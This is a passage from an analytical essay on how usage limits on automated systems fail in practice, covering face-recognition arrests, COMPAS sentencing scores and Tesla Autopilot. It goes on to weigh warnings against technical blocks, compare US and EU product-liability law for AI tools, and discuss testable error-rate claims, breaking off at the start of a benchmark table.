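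The office had a reasonable defence. It said it had never regarded the results as matches, and its policy forbade deputies to act on a lead from the software alone. One of its slides showed a correct identification that scored 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. Deputies made more than 1,000 searches in 2018, mostly for minor crimes, and the system led to dozens of arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. Gizmodo found no evidence that the office had abused the software. Hiding the scores from deputies is harder to defend, because they can't tell a strong candidate from a weak one without them.

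Amazon had also given the sheriff's office little reason to take the 99% threshold seriously. In June 2017 they had published a joint blog post on finding people in arrest photographs, with an example that used a threshold of 85%. On July 26, 2018, Amazon said it guided police to use at least 95%, and a day later it said 99%, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. According to *About-Face*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, an Amazon executive responded to Gizmodo's report by defending the sheriff's practice on the grounds that people reviewed every lead, but the company soon recommended 99% again in new guidelines.

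Amazon told Gizmodo that police who ignored its advice to use a 99% confidence threshold were not using the software irresponsibly. It wouldn't say whether it tracked the thresholds its customers used. Since Rekognition runs on Amazon's servers, the company could have set a higher default threshold for police accounts instead of relying on blog posts to recommend one.

### Police who treated a match as proof

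Washington County at least had a rule against arresting people on a match alone. Many other departments have one too, and *Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation, examined whether officers follow it. The Post identified 75 departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an unconfirmed result a "100% match".

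Fifteen of 23 departments is 65%, but that isn't an estimate for American police in general. The share among all 75 departments could be anywhere from 20% to 89%, depending on what the other 52 did. An arrest without independent evidence may still catch the right person. In Florence, Kentucky, one of four people police arrested this way pleaded guilty.

Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail after police disregarded clear instructions. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, and a detective ran a blurry still of one attacker, in a hood and a surgical mask, through the software. Its user manual stated that an image "needs to be high quality", and city policy was that results should not be the sole basis for any decision. The software returned several names, including Gatlin's. Detectives then showed photographs to the victim, who had a brain injury and said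 he remembered almost nothing, and steered him towards Gatlin. The detective who ran the search later told Gatlin's lawyer that he did not think this was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

Police could probably have cleared most of the eight wrongly arrested people the Post identified by doing ordinary detective work. Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*, notes that officers failed to check alibis in six cases and to collect key evidence in five. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* concludes that the police, not the software, are usually at fault. Jason Vernau's case supports this view. He cashed a legitimate cheque at a bank on the day of a fraud there, and the bank sent police the wrong clip, which showed him. The software identified him correctly, so a more accurate system would have picked him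 too.

Still, the software makes lineups, one of the usual checks, much less useful. It searches for people who look like the culprit, so a witness who sees the result in a lineup may well choose that person even if he is innocent. An officer who compares his photograph with the culprit's can make the same mistake. Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, link tainted lineups to at least seven wrongful arrests. An officer told only to "corroborate" a match could believe that a lineup was enough.

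In other cases, the people who made the arrest may not have known they were relying on face recognition. After a series of bank frauds in Maryland, an investigator for the bank sent a picture of the suspect to an email list. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. Williams spent six months in jail. The investigator had told police in one county that software had identified her, but police in two other counties had heard only that the suspect had been "recognized".

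Yu and Wessler count her as the fourteenth person in the United States wrongly arrested because of a false face-recognition result. Their 2026 list leaves out Vernau, presumably because the software identified him correctly. It also leaves out a North Carolina man who spent more than 50 days in jail over a crime in Jacksonville, Florida (*Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, Action News Jax, 2026). Adding both makes at least 16. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) places another Jacksonville case among "a string of wrongful arrests", and *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) faults the city's police for treating candidate matches as probable cause. The true number is almost certainly higher, because most states don't explicitly require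 police or prosecutors to disclose that they used the software.

### A risk score in the sentencing file

COMPAS is a questionnaire and scoring program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. In its guide for practitioners, the company said that the scores identify groups of higher-risk offenders and don't predict what an individual will do. It expected staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases and encouraged them to override it when they did.

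Wisconsin put COMPAS risk scores in the reports that judges read before sentencing. In 2013 prosecutors there accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His report rated him a high risk on all three COMPAS scales. In the same report, the corrections department cautioned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

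Loomis appealed, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had given other, independent reasons for it. The court allowed judges to go on considering the scores, within limits. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must also warn the judge of five things:

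- Northpointe keeps the way it calculates the scores secret.
- The scores describe groups, so they can't pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population.
- Some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders as too risky.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

This warning is excellent by the standards of most model cards. It names the task, the population and the missing evidence, and the judge receives it in the same document as the score. But Loomis's judge had already received a plain caution and still cited the score. In a 2017 comment on the case, *Harvard Law Review* doubted that the longer warning would make judges more sceptical, since it doesn't specify how serious the criticisms are or how much to discount the score.

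The court's limits are also hard to apply. A judge may use a low score to divert someone from prison but may not use any score to decide who goes there. If two similar defendants would both normally go to prison and the judge diverts only the one with the low score, the judge has used the scores to decide who goes there.

Angwin, Larson and colleagues described another Wisconsin case in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016). Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, agreed to a plea deal for a year in the county jail. The judge saw his COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. At a later hearing Tim Brennan, the founder of COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, testified that he hadn't designed the software for sentencing, though he also admitted that he had gradually "softened" on its use in courts. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said that without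 COMPAS he would probably have given Zilly a year and a half in the first place.

### Drivers and the limits on Autopilot

Tesla told drivers in its owner's manuals to use Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, only on limited-access highways and to pay full attention. Drivers could still switch it on elsewhere.

In May 2016 a driver near Williston, Florida, died when his Model S hit a lorry crossing a highway with ordinary junctions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't regulate carmakers, found that the driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated alerts. In 2017 the board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to limit the use of their systems to the conditions the systems were designed for.

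The other five replied formally. Tesla still had not done so four years later, according to a letter that the board's chair sent to Elon Musk in October 2021. It did argue to investigators that such limits don't apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. That argument leaves the decision about fitness entirely to the customer. But a private driver has no quality team, no test data and perhaps a second to notice an error. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in Florida in much the same way, when the car went under a lorry that was crossing a highway.

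The next month George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran past a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake if he made a mistake. The victims' lawyers blamed Tesla's marketing and its decision to let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

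On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury evidently thought the driver, McGee, was mostly to blame for ignoring a limit and the maker was partly to blame for how it designed and sold the system. A single jury's percentages don't measure how much each cause contributed, and McGee had already settled with the victims, so he had less reason to contest his share.

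There is better evidence on how a system's name affects drivers. For *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave about 2,000 drivers only the names of several driver-assistance systems and asked what they thought they could safely do while using them. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for the others. An owner who got that impression from the name would have to read the manual to learn otherwise. California's motor vehicle regulator ruled in December 2025 that the name was misleading, and Tesla later dropped it from its marketing there.

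### Why the limits failed

These cases had different causes and have different remedies, although critics of customers tend to describe them all as people ignoring warnings.

| Why the limit failed | Cases that fit best | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The warning never reached the user | Whisper in consulting rooms; Kimberlee Williams; possibly the stroke alerts | Make whoever passes on the product or result pass on its limits |
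| The maker's own conduct contradicted it | Autopilot; Rekognition's 85% example; Medtronic's trials of Infuse | Hold the maker to one message |
| It was too vague to act on | "High-risk domains"; "corroborate" a match | Name the task and the check |
| The user read it and overrode it for a reason | Stents; Washington County; Nabla | Record the results and compare them with the alternative |
| The user ignored it | The Gatlin case; McGee; perhaps Loomis's judge | Block the action, or make someone else approve it |

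Several cases belong in more than one row. Washington County had a reason for showing deputies more candidates, but Amazon's changing advice also made the 99% threshold look optional. Loomis's judge may have ignored the caution, or may have read it and thought the score could be mentioned alongside other reasons, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court later held. The physicians in Sweden who used ChatGPT without permission don't fit the table, because they mostly broke their hospitals' rules rather than OpenAI's.

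Only the last row directly supports the claim that customers can't be trusted with the decision. When a warning doesn't reach the people it was meant for, contradicts the advertising or is too vague, the developer or integrator could have done better. A developer that failed in this way would be an odd choice to make the final decision. Cardiologists who put stents in unlisted arteries may have been right to do so.

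These cases can't show which cause is most common. Journalists, lawyers and regulators found most of them because someone had been hurt or wrongly jailed. When a detective reads the manual and rejects a blurry picture, the case is unlikely to be reported. Mistakes are also easier to discover when the victim can prove them. Williams had social media posts tagged with locations in Oklahoma, but an innocent man who was at home alone might accept a plea deal, and his case might never be discovered.

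The cases show that a clear warning isn't enough, even for trained professionals with a legal duty to be careful. On the report that led Detroit officers to Robert Williams, Michigan's state police had printed in capitals that it was not a positive identification or probable cause for arrest, but the officers arrested him anyway. The cases can't show that warnings have no effect, because nobody compared police forces that had received a warning with similar ones that hadn't.

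### Warnings compared with technical limits

Safety engineers have long preferred to remove a hazard or put a guard around it, and to use warnings for whatever danger remains. *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) pooled earlier experiments and found that, on the whole, warnings did make people behave more safely. But most such experiments involve someone using an unfamiliar product once, whereas a nurse or a detective may see the same warning every day.

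Hospital prescribing software is a closer comparison. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of alerts about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of them. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct.

Two randomised trials by Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested whether stronger interventions work better. Both concerned warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause bleeding when taken with certain other drugs. In the first trial, a customised alert about painkillers that required a response did no better than the standard alert. Doctors dropped the dangerous order 25% of the time with the new alert and 28% with the old one. In the second trial, the software almost completely blocked orders that combined warfarin with an antibiotic. Doctors gave up the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control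 group.

The researchers stopped the second trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The trials involved different drugs and control groups, so the gap between 25% and 57% doesn't measure the exact advantage of a block. But together they suggest that a block changes behaviour more than a redesigned warning, and also stops some people who have a good reason to go ahead.

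A 99% threshold that police couldn't lower would have the same drawback. It would remove many innocent people from the results, but it would also have hidden Washington County's correct match at 96.03%. A lower threshold returns more candidates. If detectives investigate each one properly, they may solve more crimes with little harm to innocent people, but if they go straight to a lineup, the lower threshold will mostly give them more lookalikes.

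Software can enforce a limit on its use only if it can detect when the limit is broken. A car can use a map to recognise a limited-access highway, and General Motors has confined its Super Cruise system to mapped roads since 2017. Face-recognition software could reject a picture as poor as the one in the Gatlin case. But it can't detect whether a detective has checked an alibi, and COMPAS can't detect whether a judge is using a score to choose a treatment programme or a prison term. Wisconsin could have withheld the scores from judges until after sentencing, which would have limited their use more reliably than five warnings.

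Enforcing one limit may also leave another problem unsolved. In a 2022 IIHS survey, 53% of regular Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users. Restricting Super Cruise to suitable roads evidently hadn't taught drivers to pay attention on them. Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023 mainly added stronger alerts and checks on attention instead. Within five months, after further crashes in updated cars, the federal road-safety regulator had opened an inquiry into whether this was enough. To judge whether the update failed, the regulator would also need to know how many crashes it had prevented.

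Where software can't detect misuse, another person can sometimes block it. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may no longer ask for an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a lineup. Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has put a similar rule into law. Such a rule is much more precise than telling officers to corroborate a match, and a supervisor or judge can refuse a request that breaks it. Yu and Wessler list three wrongful arrests by Detroit police before the settlement and none since. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the rule works. At the earlier rate of three in five and a half years, the chance of seeing none in the next 22 months would be more than one in three, and wrongful arrests often take years to become public.

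Police officers in Austin and San Francisco also got round local bans on face recognition by asking neighbouring agencies to run their searches, according to *Arrested by AI*, a summary the Post's reporters wrote for the Online Journalism Awards.

The most promising approach may be a block that users can lift with some effort. Rekognition could hide candidates scoring below 99% until a supervisor entered a reason for seeing them, then display their scores. Washington County could still have found the man it was looking for, whose match scored 96.03%, and Amazon and the sheriff would have had a record of how often lower scores led to the right person.

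## Who pays when an unfit use goes wrong

A company has more reason to check beforehand whether its model suits the job if it expects to pay for a failure. In the United States, sales law divides much of the loss between seller and buyer, and injury law determines whether a patient can recover damages from either. Most of the sales law comes from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute whose article on sales every state except Louisiana has adopted.

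### Promises that come with a sale

Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller gives an express warranty when a factual claim, a description or a sample becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller needn't use the word "warranty", but mere praise, such as calling a tool "world-class", doesn't count. An integrator that tells a hospital its tool omits a recorded allergy in no more than 1 discharge summary in 200 has probably given an express warranty.

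Section 2-314 adds an implied warranty, a promise that applies unless the contract excludes it. Goods from a seller who regularly deals in them must be fit for the ordinary purposes of such goods. This test is easier to apply to a thermometer than to a general-purpose model, which has no obvious ordinary purpose. Since every such model makes mistakes, the buyer would also have to show that this one makes more than the trade accepts.

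Section 2-315 covers the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. In Massachusetts's version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 2-315*), the warranty arises if the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose them. The code's official comments give the example of shoes, which people usually wear to walk on ordinary ground, though a seller may know that one customer wants a pair for climbing mountains.

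Section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code in effect makes the seller pay when the seller judged whether the product was fit for the buyer's use. The seller must have had reason to know of that use, and the buyer must have relied on the seller's judgment. A developer that sells a hospital a general chatbot subscription may have no reason to know that nurses will rank patients with it. An integrator that sells the hospital a triage tool plainly knows how it will be used. But if the hospital tells the integrator which model to build on, it may have no warranty covering that choice, because according to the section's comments, a buyer who insists on a particular brand isn't relying on the seller's judgment.

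A buyer that tests the product can also lose part of its claim. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-316*, a buyer who has examined the goods as fully as it wanted has no implied warranty against defects that the examination ought to have revealed. A trial of 600 drafts would almost certainly reveal an error that occurs once in 50 drafts, but it has only about an 11% chance of revealing one that occurs once in 5,000. A hospital that ran the trial would therefore probably lose its claim over the common error but keep its claim over the rare one. The same rule applies to a buyer who refuses to examine the goods, so the hospital could not preserve its claim over the common error by refusing to run the trial.

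### "As is"

Sellers can exclude both implied warranties, and nearly all software companies do. A written exclusion must be conspicuous and must mention merchantability by name to exclude the warranty in section 2-314, but the words "as is" usually exclude both. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* explains that these requirements protect buyers from surprise. They give a hospital little protection, because its lawyers expect the clause and often can't get it removed. Vermont makes such exclusions unenforceable for new consumer goods and services, according to FindLaw's *Vermont Statutes Title 9 A. Uniform Commercial Code, § 2-316*, but hospital software presumably isn't a consumer product.

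Express warranties are harder to disclaim. If a contract promises an error rate of 1 in 200 but also disclaims all warranties, the promise normally prevails. A salesperson's spoken promise may not be enforceable if a clause makes the written contract the whole agreement, so a hospital should get the error rate in writing.

For years, Sun Microsystems' licences for the Java programming language stated that the software was not designed or intended for use in nuclear facilities, and disclaimed any warranty of fitness for that use. Some versions also listed air traffic control. Like AWS's clause on clinical decisions, the term protected the seller without identifying any specific weakness in the software.

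Many AI models have broader licences. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B under Apache 2.0, which excludes all warranties and makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". Under the contract, the European hospital alone is responsible for judging whether the model is fit for its use.

OpenAI and Anthropic have long supplied their services "as is" under their standard terms and capped their liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. A hospital that pays $50,000 a year and faces a $3 million claim could recover less than 2% of it from the developer. Large customers can negotiate better terms. Both companies have also offered to defend business customers against copyright claims, which suggests they can accept a risk when customers won't buy otherwise.

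### Whether a chatbot is a product

The UCC's warranties cover goods. American courts have mostly treated packaged software as goods, and when a contract mixes goods and services, most courts look at which predominates. A model that runs on the developer's servers and is used over the internet looks more like a service, and a free download isn't a sale. In those cases the implied warranties may never arise, which would leave the customer to rely on the contract's promises or prove that the developer was careless.

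A patient has no contract with the developer. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful, and its disclaimers generally don't bind people who never agreed to them. But courts have typically viewed software as a service rather than a product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

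The leading AI ruling came from Florida in May 2025. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had killed himself after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued the app's maker and Google. The app's maker argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The court let the design-defect claim proceed and rejected the argument that software is categorically exempt from product liability, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). It distinguished defects in the app from the ideas and expression in its output. An omitted allergy could be treated as either, because the error is in the output but the output is what the hospital bought.

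This ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so the judge assumed the mother's allegations were true. Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

The 2026 cases haven't settled the matter either. In February a California court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but the ruling was about overlap with the state cases (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In October OpenAI was still arguing, in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, that ChatGPT can't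 be considered a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

These cases all concern chatbots that talked directly to the public. A hospital tool reaches the patient through a professional, so the companies behind it would have defences that Character.AI lacked. The nearest AI case with a professional customer is about hiring. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for other companies, alleging that it discriminated against him. Judge Lin held in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it, and in May 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the suit. A vendor that takes over the customer's decision may therefore take on some of the customer's liability, at least under discrimination law.

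### Buyers who should have known

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device fulfils its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. A developer could argue that a doctor who signs an AI draft has the same role. But the doctrine doesn't normally excuse a defective design. And OpenAI's warning about Whisper got no further than the integrator, so the doctors who used the finished tool lacked the information they needed to act as learned intermediaries.

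Under the sophisticated user doctrine, a manufacturer isn't liable for failing to warn trained users about dangers they should already know. In 2008 the California Supreme Court rejected the claim of a certified technician who had inhaled toxic gas while repairing an air conditioner, because technicians with his certification should know that heated refrigerant produces the gas. By the same reasoning, a hospital in 2026 could hardly argue that it needed a warning that language models make things up, but it could argue that it needed one about a particular model that drops allergies from records longer than 50 pages, because only someone who had tested that model would know.

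A component supplier has a further defence. It is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and that integration made the product defective. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this rule to Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The mother who sued alleged that Google had contributed technology and the computing infrastructure that Character.AI needed, and the court let her claim proceed. It added that she would have had no claim against Google as a component supplier if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had published.

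The rule gives developers a reason not to help their customers. A developer that helps a hospital's integrator adapt its model makes the tool safer, but because it has participated in the integration, it has a weaker defence than a developer that supplies the model and answers no questions. Courts can limit this problem by requiring extensive involvement before they call participation "substantial". The Florida court cited an earlier case in which a company's participation didn't qualify even though it had designed car seats together with the carmaker.

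Military suppliers have the broadest protection. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. The escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew of that the government didn't. The court reasoned that without the last condition, contractors would have a reason to keep quiet about risks.

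A developer could therefore invoke *Boyle* if it had told the Pentagon how often its model mistook airliners for bombers, but not if it had hidden the figure. An "any lawful use" clause wouldn't help much in either case, because it doesn't specify how the model must perform. *Boyle* also rewards the kind of candour that Judge Henderson feared the Anthropic ruling would discourage. A supplier can satisfy both decisions by reporting the danger without reserving a right to forbid the use.

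Victims may get nothing from the supplier. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Families sued the US government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system, but a federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because the harm arose from combat. The United States later paid $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran.

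### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settled a dispute by classing software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and its developer as a manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not at fault, unless, for example, nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

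The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must pass laws to implement it. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament did so in October. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to its parliament as of December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

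Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The recitals expressly distinguish this from fitness for use, so a summarising tool that wastes its users' time is unfit but not defective. If a product is meant to prevent harm, though, being unfit also makes it defective. A smoke alarm that doesn't sound in a fire is defective because it failed at its purpose, and the same should be true of a sepsis alert.

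Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe. A developer that writes "not for high-risk domains" and then sells to hospitals will therefore get less protection from that phrase than Sun got from its nuclear clause. A technical block should protect the developer more because it changes what the product does.

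The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Once the claimant has shown a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could supply such rules once they apply.
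- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital can't claim for its own losses. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't purely professional, and the loss of non-professional data. A European in Kimberlee Williams's position couldn't claim for six months in jail as such, and a bank's customer couldn't claim for money that an AI agent lost. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that JPMorgan makes the customer bear its agent's losses.

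The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue over a wider range of harms when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for companies and doesn't compensate the people they harm.

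Customers can be manufacturers too, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that builds an assistant around a free model next year could be liable for harm the assistant causes, even if the hospital was not at fault. The hospital's patients might have no claim against the model's developer, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear whether that exemption covers a model that a company gives away to attract customers to its paid services.

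### One injured patient under both systems

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model omits a recorded allergy from 1 in 100 summaries of long records, and tells nobody. An integrator builds a discharge-summary tool on the model, promises a hospital in writing that the rate is at most 1 in 200, and caps its liability at 100,000 dollars or euros. A draft omits a penicillin allergy, a tired doctor signs it, and the patient's own doctor later prescribes penicillin. The patient suffers brain damage that will cost 2 million.

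In the United States, the patient's simplest claim is against the hospital for negligence, because its doctor signed a summary without checking it. The hospital pays 2 million and tries to recover it from the integrator. The implied warranty of fitness in Section 2-315 seems to apply, since the integrator knew the purpose and the hospital relied on it, but the contract excludes that warranty. The integrator is still bound by its written promise of 1 in 200, but the liability cap probably applies, so the hospital recovers 100,000 and bears the other 1.9 million. Some states would let it seek a larger share from the companies as fellow wrongdoers.

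The patient could also sue the companies directly, and then the cap wouldn't matter. But the court would have to accept that the tool is a product. The integrator would blame the doctor, and the developer would say it had only supplied a component. The developer's defence is weak here because the component was faulty and the developer knew it.

In the EU, the patient could claim the full 2 million from the integrator or the developer, and the doctor's carelessness wouldn't reduce what either owed. A claim against the hospital would depend on national law. If the integrator paid, it could then claim against the developer, which might argue that the integrator's design caused the defect, perhaps by cutting long records into pieces. The directive voids contract terms that limit what the patient can recover, but generally not those that divide the loss between companies.

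| | United States | EU, for a new product |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest party for the patient to sue | The hospital | The integrator or the developer |
| Effect of "as is" and the cap | Leave most of the loss with the hospital | None on the patient's claim |
| Effect of the doctor's signature | May reduce or defeat claims against the companies | Doesn't reduce the companies' liability |
| Access to the developer's tests | Broad, once the suit survives a motion to dismiss | By court order, once the claim is plausible |

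The American patient has some advantages. American courts have long allowed wide searches of an opponent's documents, which the European disclosure rule partly matches, and American juries can award far more for pain. The larger difference is that the developer in this example can expect beforehand to have a good chance of paying nothing in the United States, so it has less reason to fix the flaw or mention it.

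### Should the cheapest avoider pay?

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 50 hospitals use the discharge-summary tool and it causes ten serious injuries a year among them, each costing €400,000, for a total of €4 million.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Injuries prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
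| The developer retrains the model | €3 million | 5 | −€1 million |
| The integrator checks each draft against the allergy list | €500,000 | 7 | €2.3 million |
| Each hospital pays for a second reader | €3 million | 8 | €200,000 |

The integrator can prevent the losses at the lowest cost, so Calabresi's rule would make it pay. If the law makes the hospitals pay instead, each faces €80,000 a year in losses and would give the integrator €10,000 for a check that saves the hospital €56,000. Economists often reply to Calabresi that such bargains make the legal rule unimportant, but the bargains require hospitals to know about the flaw. If nobody has told them, they can't ask for the check and will hire second readers or do nothing.

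The answer also changes with the facts. If 20 integrators sell similar tools on the same model, retraining it prevents 100 injuries for the same €3 million and becomes well worth the money. If the injuries happen because a hospital uses the summaries to decide who sees a doctor first, the hospital can prevent them at the lowest cost by stopping that use. A rule that always made the same party pay would give the other less reason to prevent injuries, whether that means the developer testing the model or the hospital checking drafts. Courts can split the loss, as the jury did in the Benavides case against Tesla, but only after the injury and with much guesswork.

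Liability also works only if people sue. If one injury in ten leads to a claim, the integrator expects to pay €400,000 a year. Its check would save it €280,000 and cost €500,000, so it won't install the check, even though the check would save patients and hospitals far more. The real rate may be lower than one in ten. Localio and colleagues (1991) studied hospital records in New York and estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. A patient who never learns that software drafted the summary is even less likely to sue the software's maker.

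The company that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost may not have the money to pay for it. A start-up with €1 million in assets can't pay for ten brain injuries, and it has little reason to worry about losses beyond that million. The EU lets the patient collect from any liable company, which solves the patient's problem and gives developers a reason to choose integrators that carry insurance. The rule may also lead developers to refuse small clinics like Penda's for fear of lawsuits, and those clinics would lose a useful tool.

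A better rule would adopt the disclosure condition from *Boyle*. Anyone liable would compensate the patient first, and the companies and the hospital would then divide the losses among themselves. A developer or integrator that had disclosed a measured error rate for the task could leave the hospital with losses from errors within that rate, since the hospital chose to accept them. A company that hid a known flaw would bear the losses the flaw caused, whatever its contract provided. Companies might respond by disclosing every possible flaw, as drug makers do with side effects. Requiring a measured error rate for a named task would discourage that, because a company has to run a test to get one.

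## How a claim of fitness can be backed with evidence

A measured error rate helps a customer only if someone can check it. Nobody can check the statement "our tool is safe for clinical use", because whatever goes wrong, the seller can reply that it meant a different version, different patients or a less serious kind of mistake. A testable claim rules out those replies in advance by specifying the version, the task, the users, the conditions, the type of failure and the maximum rate at which that failure occurs.

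The sample statement that no more than 1 discharge summary in 200 omits or misstates a recorded allergy is close to this form, but it needs a rule for counting errors. If a draft mentions a penicillin allergy but leaves out that penicillin once nearly killed the patient, one reviewer may count an error and another may not. The developer and the hospital should agree on how to count such cases before either sees any drafts, because afterwards each will know which rule favors it. "Version" should also cover the search software and written instructions around the model, since changing either could alter the error rate as much as a new model would.

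### Why a benchmark score isn't enough

Developers more often offer a score on a general benchmark. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, which tests models on hard factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of admitting it didn't know, on the questions it didn't get right. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

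The rate doesn't show how many questions a model answered correctly, so it isn't enough for a hospital to conclude that Argon is about 15 times more trustworthy than GPT-6.2 Astra. The benchmark's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can estimate how three of the models did on every 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or incomplete |
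|---|---|---|---|
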